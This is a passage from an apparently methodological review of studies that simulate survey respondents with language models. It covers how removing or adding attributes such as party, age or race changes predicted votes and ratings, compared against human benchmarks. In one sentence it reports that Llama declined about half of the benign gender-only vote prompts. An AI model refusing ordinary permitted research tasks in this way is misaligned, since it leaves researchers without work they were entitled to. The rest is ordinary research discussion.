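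A random forest tested on its own training data is a poor measure of how predictable people are, because it can memorize them. Few of 660 people share exactly the same age, region, education, religion, ideology and so on, so a forest trained on each person's vote can largely reproduce it from those attributes. On abortion, the forest scored 0.97 for Chilean opinions, which no language model predicted with more than 52% accuracy, and 0.70 for American ones. These attributes are very unlikely to predict a new Chilean's view of abortion with 97% accuracy. Kim and Zilinsky avoided this problem in their study of American voters by testing their forests on people who were not in the training data.

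Across the three Chilean tasks, and with other characteristics held constant, the odds that Llama predicted correctly were about three times as high for people who placed themselves on the left or the right as for people who stated no position. This suggests that Llama captures the left-right divide in Chile at least roughly, and that part of its difficulty is in predicting people who take no side. But its lower accuracy for people without a clear position could also be a weakness of Llama's, since a model with good information about Chile might have made more use of their religion or class.

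The researchers also fine-tuned Llama on answers from two other rounds of the Chilean survey. If the model's only problem had been a lack of information about Chile, this should have helped, but accuracy rose by two points on the presidential vote and fell by two on each of the other tasks. This was a weak test of that explanation, though, because the researchers deliberately left out the questions and events the model would later have to predict, so the training data didn't show how ideology related to a vote for Boric.

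A better test would compare Llama with a statistical baseline, evaluated on new people with and without the political block. Adding that block raised Llama's accuracy on the Chilean presidential vote from 0.54 to 0.69. Suppose a logistic regression fitted to other Chileans also rose from 0.54 to 0.69. Llama's gain would then be small because the political attributes carry only that much information about how Chileans vote. If the regression rose to 0.85 instead, Llama would have failed to use about half of the information those attributes add. Abeliuk and colleagues report their random forest only with all attributes, so their study leaves both possibilities open. The ideology result suggests to me that limited information and Llama's failure to use it both play a part, but the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

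### Germany, with baselines

Unlike the Chilean study, *Learning from Convenience Samples* compares three kinds of model on the same people, with and without party identification as an input. The models predict how respondents to the German Longitudinal Election Study voted in 2017. The zero-shot models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and small open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The other two kinds were fine-tuned versions of the open models and three conventional classifiers: logistic regression, a random forest and CatBoost, which also uses decision trees.

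Each profile covered demographics, religiosity, left-right position, party identification, residence in the east or west, and attitudes to immigration and income inequality. The models chose among eight outcomes: six parties (counting the allied CDU and CSU as one), any smaller party, and not voting. The researchers removed party identification partly because it was by far the best predictor, and partly because people whose vote is unknown have often not reported a party identification either. A method that needs party identification to fill in missing votes would therefore fail in just the cases where a pollster wants to use it.

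The study used five-fold cross-validation. The researchers divided the respondents into five equal parts, trained each method on four parts and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. Zero-shot models were tested on the same parts without this training. In further experiments, the training data came only from students (6% of all respondents), residents of the state of Thuringia (5%) or unemployed people (2%), while the test sets still represented all respondents.

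The main score was macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the eight outcomes. F1 combines the share of predicted votes for a party that were correct with the share of the party's real voters that the model identified, and it is high only if both are high. Because each outcome has equal weight, a small party counts as much as the CDU/CSU, and a model cannot score well by predicting only the largest parties.

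With the full training data, fine-tuned models and conventional classifiers performed about equally well, and both clearly beat every zero-shot model. Removing party identification made all of them worse and hurt the zero-shot models most. Roughly speaking, the loss shared by fine-tuned models and conventional classifiers occurred mostly because German voters' choices are harder to predict by any of these methods when their party is unknown. The zero-shot models lost more because they did not make full use of the information about the vote in the other attributes.

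With all attributes, the zero-shot models mainly failed to predict that people would not vote. Without party identification, they also gave too many votes to the AfD and the Left, the parties furthest to the right and left. In an example from the appendix, GPT-4o gave the AfD 24.5% and the Left 24.3%, when the real shares among respondents were 8.2% and 9.5%. It predicted that 1.9% would not vote, but 14.5% did not. A plausible explanation is that a model given only the information that someone is on the right and opposes immigration predicts a vote for the party best known for those views, although many such people vote for the CDU/CSU.

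In *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions*, Ma, Yoztyurk and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 name Germany's most important problem from the perspective of survey respondents, rather than predict their votes. Performance improved with more attributes in the prompt, and party was the most influential of the six. The other five were age, gender, region, schooling and vocational training, so only party stated the person's politics. If the prompts had also included left-right position, party might have looked less important, as it did in Chile.

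### When the vote shares stay the same

Removing the political variables can appear harmless if one looks only at the total for each party. The appendix to *Learning from Convenience Samples* gives the average predicted vote shares, from which one can calculate each method's error. The table gives this error in percentage points as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true shares of the eight outcomes. It equals the share of votes that would have to move to another outcome to correct the prediction.

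| Training data | Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, with party | Without party | Logistic regression, with party | Without party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 7.5 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Students | 6.2 | 18.2 | 29.3 | 30.5 |
| Thuringia | 8.0 | 19.7 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| Unemployed | 25.5 | 43.6 | 31.5 | 32.6 |

The vote shares predicted by logistic regression barely change in any row. With a random training sample, this is almost guaranteed, because the method makes its average predictions match the vote shares in the training data, whichever attributes it uses. Its predictions for individuals get much worse, which a comparison of vote shares alone would not show. Macro-F1 falls by about a third in each case, from 0.237 to 0.158 with student training data, from 0.311 to 0.212 with data from Thuringia and from 0.154 to 0.107 with data from unemployed people.

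The fine-tuned Llama shows the opposite pattern. When trained on the full sample, it still performed well without party identification, which fits the study's conclusion that such models are robust to losing key predictors. But its vote shares lost far more accuracy than those of logistic regression when the training data came from a narrow group. With student data, the gap between its predicted vote shares and the true ones tripled, though it remained much more accurate than the regression. In the other two cases, removing party identification eliminated its advantage over the regression.

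Party identification seems to be what allowed the fine-tuned model to generalize from students to everyone else. Most people, whether students or pensioners, vote for the party they feel close to. A language model probably learned this rule in its original training, so it can apply it even to parties with few student supporters, whereas logistic regression has to learn a separate weight for each party from its training examples. With party identification in the profile, the Llama model trained on students predicted 16.0% for the center-left SPD, close to the true 17.1%. Without it, the predictions reverted to students' voting habits, with the SPD's share falling to 6.0% and the share of non-voters rising from 14.3% to 23.0%.

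The claim that fine-tuned models lose the least accuracy is true only under some conditions and on some measures. They lose less than zero-shot models when the training sample is large and representative, but they don't lose less than logistic regression on vote shares when the sample is narrow, which is when the study recommends fine-tuning.

### Deleting at query time and retraining

The German comparison also mixes two kinds of removal. For the zero-shot models, only the prompt changed. For the fine-tuned models and the conventional classifiers, the researchers also removed party identification from the training data, so these models could learn to predict votes without it.

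If v(m, S) is the score v(S) for a particular model m, the two losses for an attribute i are:

query-time loss = v(trained on all, all) − v(trained on all, all without i)

retraining loss = v(trained on all, all) − v(trained without i, all without i)

An invented example shows how the query-time loss and the retraining loss can differ. A researcher trains a model to predict votes from party identification and left-right position. Party is the better predictor, so the model learns to rely on it, gives left-right position almost no weight, and scores 0.60. When the researcher deletes party from the prompts without retraining, the score drops to 0.25. After retraining without party, the model uses left-right position and scores 0.45. The query-time loss is 0.35 and the retraining loss is 0.15.

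The query-time loss shows that this particular model depends heavily on party. Retraining shows that left-right position in the data can replace more than half of what party contributed. An auditor who wants to know how a model already in use treats people needs to delete attributes at query time, since retraining would produce a different model. An organization deciding whether to ask people for their religion needs to retrain to find out how well a model could predict without it. A small loss after retraining does not prove that religion was irrelevant, since the retrained model may have learned to infer it from proxies.

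The distinction also matters for the German results, because the zero-shot models' large loss has two possible sources. They may have been worse at using the remaining attributes from the start, or they may have done worse because they were not trained on prompts without party identification. Testing a model fine-tuned on complete profiles on prompts that omit party identification would help to tell these apart. If it did as badly as the zero-shot models, the fine-tuned models' robustness would come from the retraining. If it did nearly as well as the retrained version, fine-tuning would have taught it to use the other attributes even when party was available.

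### Training on incomplete profiles

Retraining a model for every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical. Hase and colleagues proposed training one model on inputs with randomly missing attributes, which takes less computation. The loss from removing attributes at query time should then be closer to the loss from retraining without them.

*PHORECAST* used this approach for reactions to public health posters. More than 1,000 Americans had rated their concern, emotions and intentions on nine-point scales, and the researchers fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the ratings. During training, they sampled demographic and personality features at a rate of 90%, answers about how much control people feel they have over their lives at 75%, and the person's answers to other questions at 30%. They wanted the model to handle the partial profiles it would receive in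 practice.

The model predicted a person's rating to within two points 77.71% of the time when given only personality attributes and 74.89% of the time when given only demographics. Random guessing is that close about 66% of the time, which leaves little room for attributes to improve accuracy. The predictions were exactly right only 32.50% of the time with personality and 30.64% with demographics. With both groups in the prompt, accuracy within two points was 78.12%. Adding demographics to personality therefore raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, while adding personality to demographics raised it by 3.2, which suggests that personality already provided most of what the model gained from age, religion, education and other demographics.

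Removing single attributes from the demographic profile had even smaller effects. Removing education lowered accuracy within two points by 1.29 points, removing gender lowered it by 0.15, and removing race lowered it by 0.05. Removing religion did not change it. Removing seven random fields at once lowered it by 2.21. The researchers describe this as graceful degradation. The small drops may also mean that the model made little use of demographics and relied on what people in general say about such posters.

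These small differences are all hard to interpret because accuracy within two points rose from 78.12% to 81.92% when the prompt contained personality and demographics but not the poster. People were reacting to the poster, so the increase can hardly be a measure of the information it provided. If leaving it out can raise accuracy by almost four points, a change of one or two points after deleting education or race is weak evidence of what those attributes contribute.

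Training with random gaps also prepares a model only for similar gaps. If each feature had an independent 90% chance of being kept, seven particular features would all be missing from about one profile in ten million. A prompt containing personality but no demographics would then be nearly as unfamiliar as if the model had trained on complete profiles. Training with much larger gaps, including whole missing groups of features, would prepare it better for block ablations. To measure how much the gaps help, researchers would have to train a second model on complete profiles and give both models the same incomplete prompts.

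## Comparing the model's reliance on an attribute with its weight among real people

Party identification predicts real people's opinions, so a model that simulates people well has to rely on it. A large change in the model's answers when party is missing from the prompt therefore doesn't by itself show a mistake. A model relies too much on an attribute when the attribute makes more difference to the model's answers than to people's own. Measuring this excess requires a human benchmark, usually a survey of the people the prompts describe.

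Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four Claude and Llama models with respondents to the World Values Survey and the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans. Their measure is η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in answers that a grouping such as political views explains:

η² = variance between the groups / total variance of the answers

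The share of variation explained by an attribute ranges from 0%, when knowing a person's group does not help predict their answer, to 100%, when everyone in a group answers alike. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For opinions on gender roles, political views explained about 10% of the variation among Americans and 60–69% in the models' answers.

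These are extreme cases. The study calculated η² only for the three GSS questions whose answers have a natural order, such as degrees of confidence. For those questions, the median excess across groupings was 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. Part of that excess may be an artifact of sample size, because the human figures come from the full survey while the models' figures come from about 100 simulated respondents per question. With seven political categories and 100 people, η² averages about 0.06 (6%) even when politics has no effect, which is far too little to explain the 67%.

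In half of the GSS comparisons, the group that gave the most extreme answers in Claude Sonnet 4.6's simulation was not the group that gave the most extreme answers among real people.

When the difference is real and the model only stretches it, psychologists speak of a stereotype with a "kernel of truth". Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, used a formula for this. If R and D are the real average positions of Republicans and Democrats on some issue, then

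predicted Republican average = R + γ × (R − D)

A positive γ (gamma) means exaggeration. If a model exaggerates both parties' positions by the same γ, the predicted gap between them is 1 + 2γ times the actual gap. On ANES questions, the models exaggerated more than human respondents who guessed the parties' positions. Some of the models' apparent exaggeration may be accurate, because the question asked where "the Democratic Party" stands, while the benchmark was where Democrats place themselves, and a party can be more extreme than its supporters. The comparison with human respondents avoids this problem because they answered the same question as the models.

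### Who believes and shares false claims

Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, compared whole blocks of attributes. They used three surveys in which people reported whether they believed certain false claims and whether they would share them. The first covered 486 Americans and dealt with health, including the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. The other two covered 377 Americans on climate change and 708 South Koreans on the politics of the pandemic.

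Each prompt described a respondent in three blocks. The first covered demographics, and the second covered attitudes and behavior, such as political leaning, trust in science and use of social media. The third described the person's social network, including how many people they talk to and how many of those people know one another. Seven models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and the Allen Institute for AI answered for every respondent, and the researchers averaged the answers over 13 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

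They then fitted an elastic net, a linear regression that shrinks weak coefficients, to predict answers from the profile, separately for real and simulated answers. R² is the share of variance that the regression predicted among respondents it was not fitted to. The last column gives the rank correlation between the simulated answers and the real answers of the people being simulated.

| Outcome | R², real answers | R², simulated answers | Correlation of simulated with real |
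|---|---|---|---|
| Health, belief | 0.069 | 0.831 | 0.244 |
| Health, sharing | 0.191 | 0.862 | 0.279 |
| Climate, belief | 0.102 | 0.759 | 0.293 |
| Climate, sharing | 0.205 | 0.752 | 0.154 |
| Pandemic, belief | 0.228 | 0.740 | 0.316 |
| Pandemic, sharing | 0.042 | 0.580 | 0.020 |

In the bottom row, the profile explained 58% of the variance in simulated willingness to share and 4% of the variance in real willingness. The models used the profile consistently, but their simulated answers were nearly unrelated to what the same people had said.

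The averaging explains some of the difference in R². Random variation between runs and models largely cancels out over 13 sets of answers, but a real person's answers keep all their randomness. A single model's answers would probably have had a lower R².

To see which blocks mattered, the researchers removed each one from the regression and calculated

share of explained variance kept = R² without the block / R² with all blocks

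Choi and colleagues found that, for simulated answers, removing attitudes and behavior caused by far the largest loss in every survey, while removing the network caused little or none. For real answers, both blocks accounted for a substantial part of the explained variance. They conclude that the models give attitudes too much weight and networks very little.

The claim about networks is the weaker of the two, because it compares shares of R² when the full R² is very different for real people and the simulation. Suppose removing the network lowers R² from 0.10 to 0.07 for real people and from 0.80 to 0.77 in the simulation. Real people keep 70% of their R² and the simulation keeps 96%, although the network explained three percentage points of variance in both. Networks can look unimportant in the simulation just because attitudes explain far too much of the variance there.

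The study also includes a more direct measure of excess reliance. The researchers pooled the real and simulated answers and fitted one regression, which for a single attribute x has the form

answer = a + b·x + c·S + d·(S × x)

S is 1 for a simulated answer and 0 for a real one. The attribute's weight is b among people and b + d in the simulation, so d is the excess. The excess was largest for attitudes and behaviors such as trust in science, political leaning and social media use, and generally smaller for network attributes. A small d can mean that the models gave an attribute about the right weight, or that it had little weight among people.

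One possible cause of this difference is the text the models were trained on. In the models' reasoning, political leaning and trust in science came up most often, and network attributes rarely did. A search of an open training corpus found several of the same attitudes and behaviors mentioned alongside misinformation. This part of the study was exploratory and doesn't establish a cause.

### Removing a block from the regression or from the prompt

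Every prompt in the misinformation study contained the full profile. The researchers removed blocks of attributes only from the regression they fitted to the answers afterwards. Like the regression that Suchecki and Florès fitted to GPT-5-mini's answers, it shows which attributes correlate with the answers but not which ones the models use.

This test and deletion from the prompt can give different results because attributes overlap. For example, a model might base its answers entirely on the politics of a person's friends. Most liberals have liberal friends, so a regression without the network block can use the person's own politics instead and lose little accuracy. But deleting the friends from the prompt could change the model's answer for everyone whose politics differ from their friends'.

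They can also disagree because the regression is linear. A model's predictions might depend on the network only in certain combinations, for instance when a person's friends all know one another and the person also distrusts science. A linear regression would miss much of that unless its variables included such a combination. Two of the three prompt formats also listed each friend separately, while the network measures were summaries such as the friends' average age. However, the general pattern was the same with the third format, which put summaries in the prompt.

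Researchers can run the regression test on people as well as models, which is a major advantage because they cannot delete someone's friends and ask the question again. A human benchmark therefore has to measure association, and comparing a model with it requires the same measure for the model. To find out whether the models ignore networks, the researchers would also need a second set of prompts without the network block.

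### How much party explains

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) measured the weight of party in three American surveys. The first asked 622 people recruited online about five issues, including climate and taxes. The second, the 2024 General Social Survey, asked 856 respondents about topics such as abortion, guns and redistribution. The third asked 1,284 people about federal spending. The prompts gave each person's age, gender, race, education, party identification and ideology.

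The study reports three statistics about party, each as a ratio to the human value:

- The party gap is the difference between the average answers of Democrats and Republicans.
- The within-party standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers vary among people of the same party.
- Party R² is the share of all variance in answers that party identification explains, which is η² with party as the grouping.

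| Model and survey | Party gap | Within-party SD | Party R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, five issues | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, GSS | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, spending | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma-4-26B, five issues | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma-4-26B, GSS | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
| Gemma-4-26B, spending | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, five issues | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

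Chance differences between samples can't explain these ratios. Party R² differed by a factor of at most 1.20 between two groups of real respondents compared in the same way. The top of the range comes from one model on one survey, though. GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a person's questions in a single call, which may have made its answers more uniform, while the two open models answered them one at a time. Without GPT-6.1-Sol, party explained 2.5 to 4.3 times as much variance in the models' answers as in people's.

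Party R² combines the other two statistics. For two parties of equal size with a gap g and a within-party SD s,

R² = (g²/4) / (g²/4 + s²)

If real Democrats and Republicans differ by 1 point on a seven-point scale and s is 1.5, R² is 0.25 / (0.25 + 2.25) = 0.10. With Qwen's ratios from the first row, the gap becomes 1.84 and s becomes 1.365, which raises R² to 0.31. But R² would also rise to 0.31 if the model got the gap exactly right and halved s, which would make the members of each party too much alike without exaggerating the difference between the parties.

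The party gap is therefore a better measure of excess reliance than party R². It shows a smaller excess, with the model's gap 1.4 to 2.2 times the human gap. The gap still does not isolate the effect of the sentence about party, because the prompts also stated ideology.

Bang and colleagues added an instruction saying that real people often hold mixed views. On the five-issue survey, this cut Gemma's party gap from 1.76 to 1.33 times the human value, but party R² fell only from 4.30 to 3.94 times, because the answers within each party became even more alike.

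Their own remedy was to give each persona invented but stable traits, such as how closely the person follows politics, what they value and on which issues they depart from their party. They drew these traits at random rather than taking them from the respondents. On the five-issue survey, with the overall totals adjusted to match real ones, the traits reduced the party gap from 1.75 to 1.12 times the human value for Qwen and from 1.95 to 1.15 for Gemma. Adding hobbies and daily routines instead left the gap at 1.67 for Qwen and 1.97 for Gemma, so longer prompts did not cause the reduction.

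On the other two surveys, the same traits overcorrected, shrinking the gap to between 0.65 and 0.83 of the human value. A model's reliance on party depends heavily on what else the prompt says about the person, so any measure of excess reliance applies only to the kind of prompt that produced it.

### Whether the same attributes matter

A model could weight attributes too heavily overall and still put the most weight on the right ones. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) looked for the attributes that help a model most. They built personas from five survey answers and compared several ways of choosing the five. One statistical method took the answers that correlated most strongly with real responses to the target question, and another took the most important variables in a random forest. Two other methods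 had the model choose, either by naming five attributes or by scoring each one from 0 to 100.

The tests used six Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and 20 questions from each of four surveys, two American and two German. The score was the distance between the predicted and real distributions of answers. Both statistical methods beat both of the model's own methods, and simple correlation did best. The models were also inconsistent across repeated runs. On average, the largest Llama named the same attribute as most important in 57% of runs, and the smallest models did so in about 15%.

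So the attributes that help a model tend to be those that statistical methods pick out in human data. Fröhling and colleagues cautiously take this as a first indication that models have learned associations similar to those among people. But models may still rely on these attributes too much, because an attribute that correlates with the real answers can move predictions in the right direction but too far. The study measured how useful the attributes were, not how much weight the models gave them. It always used five attributes and didn't compare them with five random ones or with the full set, so it's hard to tell how much the choice matters. The failure of the models' own choices is weak evidence of what they rely on, because the attributes a model names as important may not be the ones that affect its answers.

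Personas also worked better for questions that divide people than for those on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether a man may beat his wife. Without a persona, the models did better on the questions with wide agreement. Excess reliance on an attribute would produce this pattern. When almost everyone gives the same answer, an attribute can explain hardly any variation, so a model that responds to it anyway will move away from the majority.

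The misinformation surveys may be an exception to the match between people and models. In those surveys, network attributes helped predict real answers but added little to predictions of simulated ones. A researcher who chose attributes by their correlation with human answers might therefore include some that the model hardly uses.

### Combining deletion with a human benchmark

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes an experiment that compares a model's reliance on an attribute with the attribute's weight among real people. It used ANES respondents from 2020 and tested race, gender and education separately, each with three prompts: the attribute alone, the full profile, and the full profile without the attribute. The score, called gap amplification, is the slope of a regression of groups' simulated votes on their reported votes. A slope of 1 means the simulated gap between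 groups is as large as the real one, and a higher slope means the model exaggerates the gap.

Given only the attribute, Claude chose the same candidate in all 20 repetitions for every group, as if everyone in the group voted alike. Llama's slopes were 2.6 for race, 11.8 for gender and 2.0 for education. The gender slope is high partly because American men and women vote fairly similarly, so even a moderate simulated gap is many times the real one. Llama also declined to answer half of the gender-only prompts. Providing the full profile reduced the exaggeration but did not eliminate it.

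The third prompt shows where the remaining exaggeration comes from. Suppose a model has a slope of 1.5 for race with the full profile. If the slope falls to 1.0 when the sentence about race is deleted, that sentence accounts for the excess. If it stays at 1.5, the exaggeration comes from other attributes, such as party, that differ between racial groups. The benchmark alone would reveal the exaggeration but not which part of the prompt caused it. It is still needed alongside deletion to show whether the answers moved closer to real votes or further away.

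Random variation in people's answers makes the benchmark imprecise. When respondents to the five-issue survey answered again ten days later, the correlation between their two sets of answers was between 0.65 and 0.75, depending on how partisan they were. A simulation that reproduced only their stable opinions would have a party R² about 1.3 to 1.5 times the human value, so it would seem to rely too much on party. The lowest ratio that Bang and colleagues found was 2.46, well above that range.

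A human benchmark is also the right standard only for models meant to imitate people. An employer can't justify a screening model that relies on applicants' religion by showing that human recruiters rely on it just as much.

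## Rating texts as a person of a given age, race or party

People often disagree about how toxic, polite or offensive a text is, and some of the disagreement is between social groups. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), for example, linked polarized ratings of toxicity and hate speech to the raters' ethnicity in all but one of its datasets. Researchers have therefore tried describing a rater to a language model and asking it to predict that person's rating. Unlike the vote studies, which remove attributes from a prompt, most of these experiments start with a prompt that gives none and add some.

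### Every combination of attributes

Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested every possible combination of the available attributes on five tasks. The toxicity task used comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with eight attributes including race, political affiliation and the importance of religion. The sentiment task had nine attributes and used sentences about old and young people that people aged 50 and over had rated. The politeness and offensiveness tasks both used age, education, gender, occupation and race. In the last task, the model had to name which of seven emotions an event had caused, given up to seven attributes such as country and religion.

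The five models were open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They had 3 to 12 billion parameters, so they are far weaker than today's leading models. The researchers used one prompt without attributes, asking for the text's overall toxicity, politeness and so on, and other prompts asking how "a person of" certain attributes would rate the text. They averaged each result over three wordings and shuffled the answer options.

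They scored the four rating tasks with a form of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses on a five-point scale. If D is the average squared difference between the model's rating and the person's, and D₀ is the same average after pairing those ratings at random, then

kappa = 1 − D / D₀

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If D is 1.5 and D₀ is 2.0, kappa is 0.25. Emotions have no natural order, so the emotion task was scored by accuracy instead.

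The table counts statistically significant changes from the prompt without attributes. Each single-attribute test combines one attribute with one model.

| Task | Single-attribute tests | Kappa rose | Kappa fell | All attributes together, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 40 | 7 | 19 | rose for 1, fell for 1 |
| Sentiment | 45 | 0 | 19 | fell for 4 |
| Politeness | 25 | 3 | 19 | rose for 1, fell for 4 |
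| Offensiveness | 25 | 1 | 15 | fell for 3 |

Adding a single attribute improved agreement in 11 of 135 tests and reduced it in 72. Adding the full set reduced it in 12 of 20 cases. On politeness, for example, DeepSeek's kappa fell from 0.244 to 0.119 and Llama's from 0.349 to 0.239. Toxicity was the exception, with a significant loss only for DeepSeek and a rise in Qwen's kappa from 0.157 to 0.240, although the paper's text describes the full set as harmful for most models there too.

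Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that agreement peaks with one to three well-chosen attributes, but part of that peak may come from picking the best score among many combinations. Eight attributes form 28 pairs and 56 triples but only one full set, and the best of 56 noisy scores will usually beat a single one. On sentiment, DeepSeek's best prompt had five attributes and a kappa of 0.291, compared with 0.265 for no attributes, although none of the five helped on its own. There are 126 ways to choose five attributes out of nine, so a few are likely to score well by chance. The comparison between the full set and no attributes doesn't have this problem.

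### Adding an attribute also changed the question

Removing the attributes also changed the model's task from predicting how another person would rate a text to giving its own rating. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the attributes with the effect of asking about another person.

The second effect seems to be large. On politeness, Mistral's kappa fell from 0.448 to between 0.349 and 0.370, whichever attribute the prompt contained. On emotions, its accuracy rose from 48.3% to between 56.2% and 61.1%, again with any attribute. The new question, which was the same each time, seems a likelier explanation than the attributes, since it is hard to see why gender, religion and a father's occupation would all help so much.

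The published results include a few leave-one-out tests in which both prompts ask about a person. Adding age alone raised Mistral's accuracy on emotions by 12.9 percentage points, more than any other single attribute. But removing age from the full set of seven attributes lowered accuracy only from 60.1% to 60.0%, the smallest loss for any attribute. Overlap between attributes could also produce this pattern, but religion and parents' occupations are poor proxies for age, so the form of the question probably explains most of the gain. For Llama, removing religion from the full set raised accuracy from 55.4% to 57.1%.

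A better starting point would be to ask the model how "a person" would rate the text, with no other details about that person. Adding age to that prompt would change only the information given about the rater.

### Strong effects that make predictions worse

Age influenced human ratings of offensiveness more than any other attribute did. Kamruzzaman and colleagues measured this by predicting the ratings from demographics with a logistic regression and calculating each attribute's Shapley value. Age had a value of 0.37, and occupation had the second highest at 0.22. Yet for three of the five models, including age in the prompt reduced agreement with human ratings more than including any other attribute. It lowered Gemma's kappa from 0.248 to 0.152.

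| Attributes in the prompt | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.248 | 0.186 | 0.205 | 0.101 | 0.243 |
| Age | 0.152 | 0.131 | 0.158 | 0.094 | 0.179 |
| Education | 0.182 | 0.137 | 0.198 | 0.084 | 0.223 |
| Gender | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.209 | 0.088 | 0.219 |
| Occupation | 0.191 | 0.146 | 0.204 | 0.078 | 0.227 |
| Race | 0.167 | 0.139 | 0.256 | 0.085 | 0.234 |
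| All five | 0.175 | 0.117 | 0.205 | 0.087 | 0.223 |

With age in the prompt, the share of ratings that Gemma predicted exactly fell from 21.8% to 11.8%, so at least one prediction in ten changed. About 58% of the human ratings were "not offensive at all". Gemma matched only 11.8% of all ratings, so in at least 46% of cases it predicted some offense where the rater saw none. Without attributes, that minimum is 36%.

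Much of that loss may come from the changed question, because every attribute lowered Gemma's exact matches to between 11.8% and 13.8%. The emotion task provides cleaner evidence because two of its prompts asked the same question about a person and differed only in the attribute. Gemma identified 68.7% of emotions when the prompt gave the person's age and 41.8% when it gave their field of study, compared with 72.6% without attributes. The attributes must account for the 27-point gap between the age and field-of-study prompts, which means that at least 27% of Gemma's answers differed between them.

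So an attribute can strongly affect a model's output and make it less accurate. Age and field of study influence Gemma's predictions without making them more accurate, so a test that looked only for gains in accuracy would miss their effect. The flip rate, the share of predictions that change, would measure this influence directly, but Kamruzzaman and colleagues don't report it. They did examine the models' internal activity and found that adding an attribute to DeepSeek's prompts replaced about 70–80% of its most active neurons in most tests, generally more than in the other models, but no single attribute significantly improved its predictions.

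How strongly an attribute influenced human ratings did not predict whether it would help a model. None of the 25 correlations between influence and model performance, one for each model and task, was significant. Kamruzzaman and colleagues suggest that an attribute helps when its subgroups react to the same words in similar ways. They argue that when men and women react to opposite words, no single persona prompt can fit both. But each prompt described only one rater, so it never had to fit both, and an attribute should be more informative when its subgroups disagree. The researchers also acknowledge that the emotion results don't fit their explanation.

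### How little the attributes explain

An earlier study by Beck, Schuff and colleagues, *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023), also found large changes in predictions but small gains in accuracy. They gave 17 models profiles of gender, race, age, education and political affiliation on seven datasets. In extreme cases, more than 80% of predictions changed, but accuracy rose by at most 8 percentage points. InstructGPT's accuracy in predicting individual ratings rose from 43% to 44% on toxicity and from 34% to 37% on sentiment. No text led to a changed prediction in all 17 models.

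Five of the seven datasets had no information about the raters, so Beck and colleagues borrowed profiles from another dataset. Any gain on those five can't come from knowing who rated the text. It may come from taking a majority vote over several prompts, which can improve predictions by itself.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, explained why the gains were so small. They used regression to measure how much of the variation in human ratings depends on facts about the rater, while allowing for differences between texts. These facts explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation across ten sets of ratings, whereas a similar set of facts explained 72% for votes in the 2012 US presidential election. Even a model that used these facts perfectly could therefore only slightly improve its predictions of most ratings. The figure was 2.9% for offensiveness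 in the collection of ratings that Kamruzzaman and colleagues used, so all five predictors were weak, including age, the best of them.

They also had six large models predict ratings with and without a persona. On one toxicity dataset, adding the persona reduced the average error by 0.22 points on the five-point scale, but kappa was almost unchanged, and GPT-4's kappa fell from 0.24 to 0.20. The persona apparently brought the overall level of the ratings closer to people's but didn't improve predictions of who would rate which text higher. Whether an attribute appears to help can therefore depend on the score used.

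The 2026 results confirm that adding a profile improves predictions of individual ratings only slightly and inconsistently. They also show that a full profile is a poor default, which earlier comparisons could not establish because they tested only a full profile against none.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, argue that scoring predictions rater by rater hides a benefit of including demographics. Nine models predicted whether each rater would find a text offensive. Including demographics raised balanced accuracy, which gives the two answers equal weight, only from 0.587 to 0.589. But the squared error in the predicted share of raters who took offense fell from 0.191 to 0.132. They attribute this to averaging. If personal quirks add a variance of σ² to each rating, they add only σ²/n to the average of n ratings,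 while differences between groups remain. No single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation among people who rated the same text.

Some of that improvement may not depend on information about the raters. Without demographics, every rater of a text gets the same prompt, so a model that answers consistently predicts that everyone or no one will take offense. Adding demographics makes the prompts differ, and the predicted shares then fall in between. If 40% of raters find a text offensive, any prediction between 0% and 80% has a smaller error than a prediction of 0%, whatever made the answers vary. When Wang and colleagues reduced the shares to a yes or no for each text, adding demographics raised balanced accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points.

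They also asked the models directly how offensive people in general would find each text. Without demographics, the models put the figure below 10% for 37.1% of texts, compared with 26.9% when the prompt described a rater. The true proportion was 16.8%. Mentioning anyone's demographics seems to make models expect more disagreement. Removing them could therefore reduce accuracy even if the model had made little use of the particular rater's age or race. Substituting another rater's attributes would help show whether the loss came from removing that rater's details or from removing any mention of demographics.

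### Wording, format and order

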